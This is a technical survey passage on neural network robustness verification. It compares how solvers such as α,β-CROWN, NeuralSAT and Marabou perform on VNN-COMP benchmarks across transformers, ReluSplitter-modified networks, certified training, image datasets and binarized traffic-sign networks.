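Some instances with attention are easy to verify. Troxell and colleagues built 17 instances around a single softmax attention layer, with margins large enough that a hand-derived bound proves robustness. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved all 17, while Marabou and nnenum could not process the layer. On 18 instances with linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler weighting, only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could run, and both proved all 18.

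### Small vision transformers that are hard to verify

The competition's vision transformer benchmark has two CIFAR-10 classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its instances use ε = 1/255 and a 100-second time limit. The first network has two layers and cuts the image into four patches. The second has three layers and 16 patches. Each of its attention heads, which run copies of the attention calculation in parallel, therefore computes at least 256 scores per layer. The proposers had already simplified the networks, for instance by replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of test images correctly.

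In 2025 the best solver left 37.5% of the instances unsolved, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 α,β-CROWN left 38.5% unsolved, so a year of development brought it no visible gain here. Its 2026 results on other benchmarks show how little the parameter count says about difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5% |
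| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 100% |

The properties differ between rows, so the table can't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks are the most comparable. They have the same number of inputs and the same time limit, and both sets were filtered to remove images that simple linear bounds could verify. The CIFAR-100 set kept some images with counterexamples, which are easier to solve. Even excluding the 33 images it falsified, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the CIFAR-100 set, compared with 61.5% for transformers about 40 times smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks.

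In 2026, another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. If the proofs are correct, the benchmark is solved, but there are reasons to wait for confirmation. The proposers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound solvers, the problem that *SoundnessBench* was built to address. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances.

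### Making the same network harder to verify

Comparisons between architectures always change several things at once. Li and Nguyen (2025) come close to a controlled experiment in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function.

ReluSplitter starts with a neuron that is active throughout the allowed inputs, so its weighted sum z lies between two positive numbers l and u. It picks an offset τ between l and u and replaces the neuron with

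h₁ = max(0, z − τ), h₂ = max(0, τ − z), h = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + τ).

h₁ − h₂ equals z − τ whether the sum is above or below τ, so h still equals max(0, z). But z − τ can be positive or negative, so h₁ and h₂ are both unstable. The full method also multiplies the inputs of h₁ and h₂ by random factors and cancels these factors afterwards.

In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, so z lies between 3 and 7. With τ = 4.5, the input to h₁ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to h₂ from −2.5 to 1.5. The change raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four, and so the number of possible cases from 4 to 16. It also loosens the bounds. Before the change, a solver could represent the neuron's output exactly as z. If it now encloses h₁ and h₂ separately between straight lines, its estimate of the output can be wrong by up to 0.94 in either direction.

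In a convolutional layer, ReluSplitter has to replace a whole filter, because all positions share its weights. It chooses the τ that makes the neuron unstable at as many positions as possible.

The rewritten network is also larger and has an extra layer, which alone could slow a solver down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network with the same added neurons and layer, but with parameters that create no new instability. They used only instances that the solvers could finish within 60 or 120 seconds, changed only the first ReLU layer, and tripled the time limit for the modified versions. A slowdown of 1 in the table means a run took twice as long as on the original network. The last column gives the median, across instances, of the slowdown beyond the control's.

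| Networks | Solver | Mean slowdown, control | Mean slowdown, ReluSplitter | Median extra slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.32 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.02 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.73 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.25 |
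| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.01 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.79 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.00 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.68 |

Extra size alone usually added little time, but extra instability made some instances much slower. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN's largest slowdown was about 149, but its median slowdown was close to zero. Many of the original instances were so easy that loading the network took most of the time, and extra unstable neurons add little time when the solver doesn't need to split. The harder the original instance was, the more the rewrite tended to slow it down.

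The means probably understate the effect on hard instances, because runs stop at the time limit. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 of the rewritten CIFAR-10 instances that had timed out, now with a 20-minute limit, only seven finished. The original version of each had taken less than two minutes.

The experiment doesn't isolate instability perfectly. The random factors differ between the rewritten network and the control, and Li and Nguyen note that such scaling can loosen some kinds of bound. α,β-CROWN also timed out on some residual control networks, even though it solved both the original and the destabilised versions. These timeouts explain why the control slowdown is so high in that row, and they show that an apparently harmless change of structure can make a solver time out.

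*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a solver that looks for neurons that become stable partway through the search. Finding them reduces the number of cases to check.

The best solvers can now solve ReluSplitter instances. In a 2026 competition benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 108, and PyRAT solved 94.

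### How training changes stability and margins

Standard training lowers the average error on the training images but doesn't limit how wide the intervals become. Adversarial training also lowers the error on attacked images, which tends to move the decision boundary away from the training images. But it covers only the points tried during the attack, so the bounds can stay loose even if the real margin is large. This is one reason the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues had much larger safe radii but also far more timeouts.

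Certified training includes the bounds themselves in the quantity that training minimises. The simplest version, interval bound propagation or IBP, uses

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss.

The worst-case loss uses the lowest score that the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class. Training can reduce it by shrinking the weights that widen the intervals and by moving weighted sums away from zero, so that more neurons are stable. This lowers accuracy, because some weights that would classify more images correctly also give wide intervals. A larger κ gives tighter bounds but usually lowers accuracy more.

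In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) compared the three kinds of training on small networks with about 191,000 parameters. They tested 512 images at each radius, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of images verified.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.01 | MNIST, ε = 0.06 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.002 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.004 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.008 |
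|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 13 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 30 | 63 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 58 |
| IBP | 18 | 77 | 75 | 51 | 10 | 0 |

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that certified training works best on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10, but their MNIST figures make this conclusion doubtful. The verified share of a fixed network cannot rise with the radius, because a proof at ε = 0.06 also covers ε = 0.01. Yet for IBP on MNIST, it rises from 18% to 77%. Sampling 512 images gives an error of only about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the rise. The MNIST figures must contain an error or come from different networks at different radii.

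The CIFAR-10 comparison is also uneven, because the adversarial network was trained at a radius of 8/255 and the IBP network at only 2/255. The percentages are probably not certified accuracy in the usual sense, which is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly and a solver proves robust. The adversarial network reached 94% at the smallest radius, and a network this small is very unlikely to classify that many CIFAR-10 images correctly. The percentages may cover only the images the network classified correctly.

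A more reliable recent figure for MNIST is 76% at ε = 0.3, which Zhou and colleagues reached in 2025 on an older test network. The competition's CORA benchmark also allows a fairer comparison of training methods, because it uses one architecture trained on three datasets with three methods.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Kaulen's 2026 competition benchmark, "challenging certified training", shows that certified training can work on CIFAR-10. It uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes a loss on attacked images with the interval loss. Three have a standard seven-layer design called CNN-7, and three are wider versions of it. Kaulen's 60,000 test runs of α,β-CROWN, described in the first section, used these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of figures come from Ladner and colleagues. The last column adds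 the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give an upper bound, which assumes that every unsolved image is robust.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
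| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The 66% at 2/255, a radius of about 0.0078, shows that interval-based training can work on CIFAR-10. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that the interval error may grow too large with 3,072 inputs, but MTL-IBP also gives useful guarantees on TinyImageNet, which has at least three times as many. The difference more likely comes from the network and the training recipe. Deshmukh and colleagues used fully connected networks, and they note that convolutional networks may behave differently.

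Certified training still lowers accuracy substantially. Convolutional networks with ordinary training commonly classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The CNN-7 trained for perturbations of 2/255 gets 83.5%, and the one trained for 8/255 gets 57.2%.

Timeouts were less common at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the box of allowed inputs is four times as wide. This is probably because training for the larger radius forces the intervals to be much tighter. The difficulty of verifying a network at a given radius therefore depends partly on whether it was trained for that radius.

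The effect of width also depends on training. At 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network had more than twice as many timeouts as the normal one, but at 8/255 the two had almost the same number. At 2/255, the normal network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.0% against 60.3%, but the wide one could overtake it if a solver proved it robust on most of the images that timed out. A report that ranks networks by certified accuracy should therefore also give the timeout rate.

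### The challenging certified training benchmark

Kaulen chose ten instances per network from these runs, 60 in all. For each network, α,β-CROWN had solved two in less than 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per instance.

| Solver | Verified | Falsified | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|
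| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 27% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18% |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 7% |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 5% |

The share of instances solved mostly reflects how Kaulen chose them. α,β-CROWN finished about 95% of the original 60,000 runs but only 63% of this sample, where it had already failed on 30% of the instances with a longer time limit. The shares are useful for comparing solvers, but the comparison may not be neutral because Kaulen selected the instances using α,β-CROWN's running times.

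SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the best solvers but did not prove any properties. It ran without a graphics card, so lack of time may have contributed, but linear bounds alone were probably too loose for these images. Even on networks trained to have tight bounds, the remaining hard cases still need branch and bound.

### What to measure before running a verifier

These checks take little time compared with a full run, and most of them need only a few images:

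- Run the solver on one image at a tiny radius to confirm that it supports every layer.
- Count the ReLUs, max-pooling groups and attention products in each layer. Do not rely on the number of parameters.
- Compute the unstable fraction at the planned radius, first with intervals and then with linear bounds. For smooth activations, Troxell and colleagues count a neuron as unstable if its slope varies by more than a chosen threshold over its interval.
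- Record the average interval width after each layer. A sudden jump shows where the bounds become loose.
- Compare the lowest margin that an attack finds with the lower bound from linear relaxation. If the bound is positive, the instance needs no splitting. If the bound is far below zero while the attack's margin is positive, expect a long search.
- Find out how the network was trained and for what radius. Certified training at or above the planned radius is a good sign, while standard training often means loose bounds.
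- Measure standard accuracy and leave out misclassified images, which would otherwise count as easy counterexamples.

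## Comparing results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and larger image sets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 instances usually also differ in their networks, perturbation radii and how the images were selected. So if a solver finishes 90% of its MNIST instances and 60% of its CIFAR-10 instances, the gap doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is harder to verify.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the dataset, a comparison must keep the architecture, training method, solver, machine and time limit the same. Short time limits can distort the results because some solvers take a long time to start. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues measured start-up times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. The competition adjusts each solver's limit for this, but a private test with a flat 30-second limit would leave NNV only about half of that time for verification.

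The radius is harder to hold fixed, because "the same radius" can mean several things. The simplest choice is the same ε in pixel units, which suits someone who wants to guard against a known amount of sensor noise. Another is the same fraction of the largest radius at which a network could be robust on every training image. Going by the closest pairs of images that Maleki and Adibi report, ε = 0.03 is about 8% of that limit for MNIST and about 28% for CIFAR-10, so matching the MNIST fraction would mean lowering ε to about 0.009 for CIFAR-10. A third option is to choose, for each network, the radius at which an attack succeeds on a set percentage of the images, such as 20%.

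Preprocessing can hide a difference in radius. Many networks take pixel values already divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008) appears in the property file as about 0.031.

The images should be a random sample, or at least be filtered by the same criteria for every dataset. Researchers should also count proofs and counterexamples separately, since either can account for a high share of solved cases.

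### One architecture on three datasets

The CORA benchmark, from the developers of the CORA solver, comes close to meeting these conditions. Ladner and colleagues describe fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers in the same format as CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network uses standard training, one uses interval bound propagation (IBP), and one uses set-based training, which passes a zonotope around each training image through the network.

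All nine networks have 1,750 ReLUs, but the first layer must vary with the input size. It has 196,250 parameters for MNIST and 768,250 for the colour images, so the networks have about 575,000 and 1.1 million parameters in total.

There are 60 properties and 180 instances, so each property applies to three networks. The time limit averages 30 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 25 instances, falsified 127 and left 28 unsolved.

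The competition's table of running times identifies the instances only by number, from 0 to 179, but the times indicate where the input size changes. Bright, a new solver from the University of Kent, took about 1.2 seconds to find a counterexample just before instance 60 and about 2.7 seconds from there on. Vibecheck's times also rise slightly at that point. The last 120 instances are therefore almost certainly the two colour datasets, and the first 60 are MNIST. Vibecheck's results then divide as follows:

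| Instances | Inputs | Verified | Falsified | Unsolved | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59: MNIST | 784 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 65% |
| 60–119: one colour dataset | 3,072 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 120–179: the other colour dataset | 3,072 | 5 | 48 | 7 | 88% |

The larger images are easier by the share solved (94% for the two colour datasets together, against 65% for MNIST) but much harder by the share proved (4% against 33%). Both differences arise because counterexamples are so common on the colour images.

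It is less clear why counterexamples are so common. The benchmark's description doesn't give the radii, so the colour networks may be less robust at the same radius or may have been tested at a larger one. It also doesn't mention removing misclassified images, each of which would be an immediate counterexample.

The order of the results may also reflect how the networks were trained. The last seven MNIST instances run proof, counterexample, unsolved, proof, counterexample, unsolved, proof. If the three networks are tested in turn on each image and this cycle runs through all 60 instances, there would be 20 of each result, which is close to the actual totals of 20, 19 and 21. In that case, one MNIST network would be provably robust on nearly every image, another would have a counterexample on nearly every image, and the third would nearly always time out.

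The second colour dataset fits the same pattern, with all of its proofs at the same position in the cycle as the MNIST proofs. Vibecheck proved 5 of the 20 instances at that position (Bright proved another) and falsified 37 of the 40 at the other two. The table doesn't show which training method belongs to which position, although the network with the most counterexamples is probably the one with standard training. If this reading is right, training alone determined whether most MNIST images gave a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, since the architecture, image and radius were the same. Training made no visible difference on the first colour dataset, where all three networks failed on every image.

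Branch and bound adds little on this benchmark. SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 147 of the 180 instances, five fewer than the two best solvers. On MNIST, it proved 19 instances, while Vibecheck proved 20. So most instances seem to have bounds tight enough for an immediate proof, a counterexample that is easy to find, or bounds too loose for 30 seconds of search to tighten enough.

The benchmark also shows that the percentage of instances solved can be misleading when comparing solvers. NNV solved 58% of the instances and nnenum 12%, but all 104 of NNV's results were counterexamples, while nnenum proved 21 properties and found one counterexample. Someone who needs proofs would therefore be better off with nnenum on this benchmark.

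### One convolutional design on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Kaulen's runs for the challenging certified training benchmark allow a better comparison for convolutional networks. The design, training method, solver and time limit are the same for both datasets, and Kaulen did not filter out easy images. The main remaining differences are the radius, the number of classes and the input size.

The raw timeout rates need correcting because misclassified images require no search, and the normal CNN-7 misclassifies far more images on TinyImageNet (59%) than on CIFAR-10 (16% at the smaller radius). The table therefore gives certified images and timeouts as shares of correctly classified images, calculated from Ladner and colleagues' figures.

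| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 79% | 7.9% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 71% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 62% | 2.3% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 60% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 67% | 5.7% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 68% | 9.6% |

Before the correction, the normal CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had 2.8 times as many timeouts as the TinyImageNet network. Afterwards, it had 1.4 times as many, so about half of TinyImageNet's apparent advantage came from its lower accuracy.

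For both the normal and the wide design, the timeout rate on TinyImageNet falls between the two rates on CIFAR-10. Changing the radius, and training for that radius, affected the timeout rate more than switching to images with at least three times as many inputs. However, TinyImageNet also has the smallest of the three radii, and nobody ran these networks on it at 2/255. The larger images might well be harder at equal radius.

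### Fully connected MNIST networks and convolutional CIFAR networks

Many published comparisons change the architecture along with the dataset. Troxell and colleagues ran five solvers on two older benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21. MNIST_fc has 90 instances on fully connected MNIST networks. Oval21 has 30 instances on convolutional networks, which they describe as trained on MNIST and CIFAR-related tasks. Each solver had up to 360 seconds per instance on a server without a graphics card, and the average times below count each timeout as 360 seconds.

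| Solver | MNIST_fc solved | oval21 solved | MNIST_fc average time | oval21 average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 41 of 90 (46%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 225 s | 237 s |
| Marabou | 38 of 90 (42%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 212 s | 111 s |
| NeuralSAT | 35 of 90 (39%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 267 s | 161 s |
| PyRAT | 47 of 90 (52%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 163 s | 284 s |
| nnenum | 37 of 90 (41%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 209 s | 329 s |

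Three of the five solvers did better on oval21, even though at least some of its images are larger. Marabou and NeuralSAT did better by more than 20 percentage points. PyRAT and nnenum did worse on oval21, by even larger margins. Results from Marabou alone would therefore give the opposite ranking of the benchmarks' difficulty to results from nnenum alone.

The convolutional layers probably help, because their small filters keep the first layer's intervals narrow. MNIST_fc also contains the 16 instances with extremely loose interval bounds, and Troxell and colleagues suggest that this looseness is the main obstacle for the solvers there.

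Those 16 instances are enough to change the comparison for α,β-CROWN. If it solved none of them, it solved 41 of the other 74, or 55%, which is more than its 50% on oval21. Its original lead on oval21 was also small enough that one or two different outcomes there would have erased it, since each oval21 instance is worth 3.3 percentage points.

oval21 has hard instances of its own, the seven with an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. Input size may well contribute to their difficulty, but the overall solved share hides this because it averages them with 23 others.

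### Filtered images on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks look well matched. Both use residual networks with eight blocks, have 200 instances and allow 100 seconds for each. The images have 3,072 inputs for CIFAR-100 and 9,408 for TinyImageNet. Ladner and colleagues give these results for 2026:

| Solver | CIFAR-100 verified | CIFAR-100 falsified | CIFAR-100 solved | TinyImageNet verified | TinyImageNet falsified | TinyImageNet solved |
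|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% | 100 | 36 | 68.0% |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% | 104 | 36 | 70.0% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% | 75 | 35 | 55.0% |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 52.5% | 80 | 10 | 45.0% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% | 0 | 35 | 17.5% |

The two best solvers and Bright did better on the larger images of TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT did about equally well on both, and PyRAT and NNV did worse on TinyImageNet. Among instances that no solver falsified, α,β-CROWN proved 76% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on TinyImageNet, so counterexamples don't explain the best solvers' better results on the larger images.

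Network size may be one reason α,β-CROWN solved 88.5% of the instances on TinyImageNet but only 80% on CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet has one medium-sized network, with 17 convolutional layers. Half of the CIFAR-100 instances use a network of the same depth, and the other half use a larger one with 19 convolutional layers. The larger network would account for the whole gap if α,β-CROWN solved 88.5% of the instances on the medium CIFAR-100 network and 71.5% on the large one.

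The filter on the images is a deeper problem. Removing every image that CROWN (linear bounds without splitting) can verify makes the benchmark better at separating strong solvers, but the solved share no longer describes the network as a whole. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Each network has 1,000 correctly classified images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by simple linear bounds | 800 | 300 |
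| Proved by splitting | 100 | 500 |
| Falsified | 50 | 100 |
| Unsolved | 50 | 100 |
| Solved share of all images | 95% | 90% |
| Solved share after removing the first row | 75% | 86% |

Network A is easier to verify, but it looks harder after filtering because the filter removes most of its easy images. The same could happen with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The proposers trained the networks for these datasets with CROWN bounds, so CROWN probably verifies many of the images, but the descriptions don't include the number of images the filter removed from each dataset.

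SuperSimple relies on CROWN and a somewhat tighter version of it, so it proved no properties on either benchmark after the filter was applied. On the CORA benchmark, it proved 21 of the 25 properties that the best solvers proved.

The number of counterexamples also depends on which images the proposers chose. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch solvers that report false proofs. The 33 falsified instances therefore don't measure how often these networks fail on ordinary images. To measure that, researchers should take a random sample from the test set and report how many images are settled at each stage: misclassification, attack, linear bounds and splitting.

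### An earlier study at equal radius

In 2023, König, Bosman and colleagues compared the datasets more systematically in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*. They collected 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested 100 images on each at ε = 0.012, chosen as the median of values in the literature. Each solver had one processor core, 3 GB of memory and an hour per instance.

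Twenty-five networks for each dataset used only ReLU activations and no max pooling, which gives 2,500 instances per dataset. All five solvers could run on these networks in principle:

| Solver | MNIST solved | CIFAR-10 solved |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Verinet | 1,799 | 841 |
| At least one solver | 1,913 (77%) | 972 (39%) |

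This is the clearest evidence among these comparisons that CIFAR-10 instances tend to be harder at the same radius. The size of the drop depends heavily on the solver. nnenum fell from 70% on MNIST to 3% on CIFAR-10, while BaBSB fell only from 14% to 12%. Neurify solved slightly more on CIFAR-10, mostly because it accepts only images stored with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it missed came from networks that use three.

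The study's networks came from the literature and were not matched in architecture or training, so the overall drop can't be attributed to input size. The shared radius of 0.012 is also more demanding on CIFAR-10. By Maleki and Adibi's measure, it is about 3% of the limit for MNIST and 11% for CIFAR-10. Bosman and colleagues later found that the average safe radius of ordinary networks was at least 0.03 on MNIST but at most 0.002 on CIFAR-10. On such networks, 0.012 would be well within the safe range for most MNIST images and outside it for most CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 instances should then have included many counterexamples, but König and colleagues' totals combine proofs and counterexamples, so we can't tell from them whether the solvers missed mainly one kind.

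The contrast is even sharper for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, where Verinet solved 1,137 of the 1,200 MNIST instances and none of the 1,200 CIFAR-10 instances. A random sample of CIFAR-10 images normally includes some that the network misclassifies, and those take almost no work to falsify. Unless König and colleagues removed them, the zero is more likely due to a technical obstacle, such as the memory limit, than to 1,200 hard searches.

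The average running times in this study are also easy to misread because they leave out the hardest instances. Neurify averages 235 seconds on CIFAR-10, although it left 1,585 of the 2,500 instances unsolved. Counting each of those as 3,600 seconds would put the average above 2,280 seconds. The published figure fits only if it covers just the 972 instances that at least one solver finished. The CIFAR-10 average leaves out far more hard instances than the MNIST average does.

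The *Veriphi* study by Deshmukh and colleagues adds little to this comparison because its MNIST and CIFAR-10 results have no radius in common. The MNIST figures start at ε = 0.01, while the CIFAR-10 figures end at 0.008. The doubts about the MNIST figures also limit their use here.

### The results side by side

The table gives the newest figures for each set of networks. "Property files" means that the benchmark's description gives no radius, so readers have to look it up in the VNN-LIB files. The CNN-7 rows count misclassified images as falsified. The rows for MNIST_fc and oval21 give the range across five solvers. The rows from König and colleagues count instances that at least one solver finished. The row for VGG-16, which has the largest images, includes properties that change only one pixel.

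| Dataset | Network | Radius | Limit per instance | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CORA, fully connected | Property files | 30 s | Vibecheck: 20 verified, 19 falsified, 21 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CORA, fully connected | Property files | 30 s | Vibecheck: 5 verified, 108 falsified, 7 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| MNIST | MNIST_fc, fully connected | Property files | 360 s, no graphics card | 35 to 47 of 90 solved | Troxell and colleagues |
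| MNIST and CIFAR tasks | oval21, convolutional | Property files | 360 s, no graphics card | 3 to 20 of 30 solved | Troxell and colleagues |
| MNIST | 25 ReLU networks | 0.012 | 3,600 s, one core | 1,913 of 2,500 solved | König and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 ReLU networks | 0.012 | 3,600 s, one core | 972 of 2,500 solved | König and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7, certified training | 2/255 | 1,000 s | α,β-CROWN: 6,604 verified, 2,738 falsified, 658 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
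| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7, certified training | 8/255 | 1,000 s | α,β-CROWN: 3,549 verified, 6,317 falsified, 134 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | CNN-7, certified training | 1/255 | 1,000 s | α,β-CROWN: 2,781 verified, 6,983 falsified, 236 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Two small vision transformers | 1/255 | 100 s | α,β-CROWN: 123 verified, 0 falsified, 77 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
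| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks | Property files | 100 s | α,β-CROWN: 127 verified, 33 falsified, 40 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network | Property files | 100 s | α,β-CROWN: 139 verified, 38 falsified, 23 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | Property files | 20 min on average | α,β-CROWN: 18 verified, 0 falsified, 0 unsolved | Ladner and colleagues |

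## Comparing results on traffic-sign data

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. In the 2023 and 2026 competitions, solvers found many counterexamples for networks trained on it but proved no properties. The type of network and the choice of radii seem to explain this more than the photographs or their size do.

### The dataset and the three networks

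Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, report that the dataset has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The photographs range from 25 × 25 to 243 × 225 pixels, so anyone who trains a network on them has to resize them first, which makes the input dimension a design choice. Enlarging a 25 × 25 photograph to 64 × 64 pixels gives the network 12,288 inputs but adds no detail.

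The competition benchmark uses binarized networks, in which nearly every weight is either −1 or 1. Each such weight can be stored in one bit instead of the usual 32, and multiplying by it either leaves a number unchanged or flips its sign. This makes binarized networks attractive for small devices in cars. They are less accurate than the best ordinary networks, one of which classifies 99.46% of the GTSRB test images correctly.

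Postovan and Erașcu submitted three networks, one for each image size:

| Pixels a side | Inputs | Parameters | Parameters that are not binary | Max pooling and batch normalisation | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,700 | 1,005,584 | 0 | No | 81.5% |
| 48 | 6,912 | 905,120 | 832 | Yes | 95.3% |
| 64 | 12,288 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | Yes | 96.5% |

For each of the three networks, three test images were drawn at random and checked at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the 0 to 255 scale). This gives 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

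The benchmark's difficulty has been attributed to the number of parameters, inputs and classes, and to the lack of zero weights. The parameter count is a weak explanation, because almost all of the 30-pixel network's parameters belong to the output layer, which is linear and needs no relaxation. That layer has 1,003,104 parameters, while the two convolutional layers, with 16 filters of 3 by 3 and 32 filters of 2 by 2, have only 2,480. The difficulty comes from the 35,872 neurons in the convolutional layers, each of which feeds a sign activation.

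### What the sign activation does to bounds

The sign activation returns 1 if the weighted sum z is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. If z ranges from l to u and this interval spans zero, the best straight lines around the output h are

h ≤ 1 − 2z/l and h ≥ −1 + 2z/u,

or the constants 1 and −1. At z = 0 the upper line gives 1 and the lower line gives −1, however narrow the interval is. For a ReLU, by contrast, the error shrinks with the interval. If z lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the lines around a ReLU are never more than 0.005 from the true value, while the lines around a sign activation are still 2 apart at the jump.

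A margin that depends on two opposed neurons shows the effect:

μ = 1 + sign(z) + sign(−z), with z between −r and r.

The two signs cancel unless z = 0, where both equal 1, so the true minimum is 1. Bounding each neuron separately gives μ ≥ 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, whether r is 10 or 0.001. A smaller radius helps only if it makes neurons stable.

Splitting removes the error. Once the solver assumes z ≥ 0, sign(z) is exactly 1 and the bound rises to 1. The case z ≤ 0 works the same way. But fixing a sign neuron also makes its output constant. If the solver fixes every neuron in the 30-pixel network, the margin no longer depends on the image, and the solver only needs to check whether some allowed image produces that combination of signs. It therefore has to reason about which combinations are possible, much as in the SAT ReLU benchmark.

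A mixed-integer program can express this exactly. With a switch a that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are

h = 2a − 1, z ≥ l(1 − a), z ≤ ua.

If a can take any value in between, these constraints reduce to the two sloping lines above, so the optimiser starts from the same loose bound. The α,β-CROWN team probably used such an encoding in 2023. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) note in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the tool needed a Gurobi licence for this benchmark.

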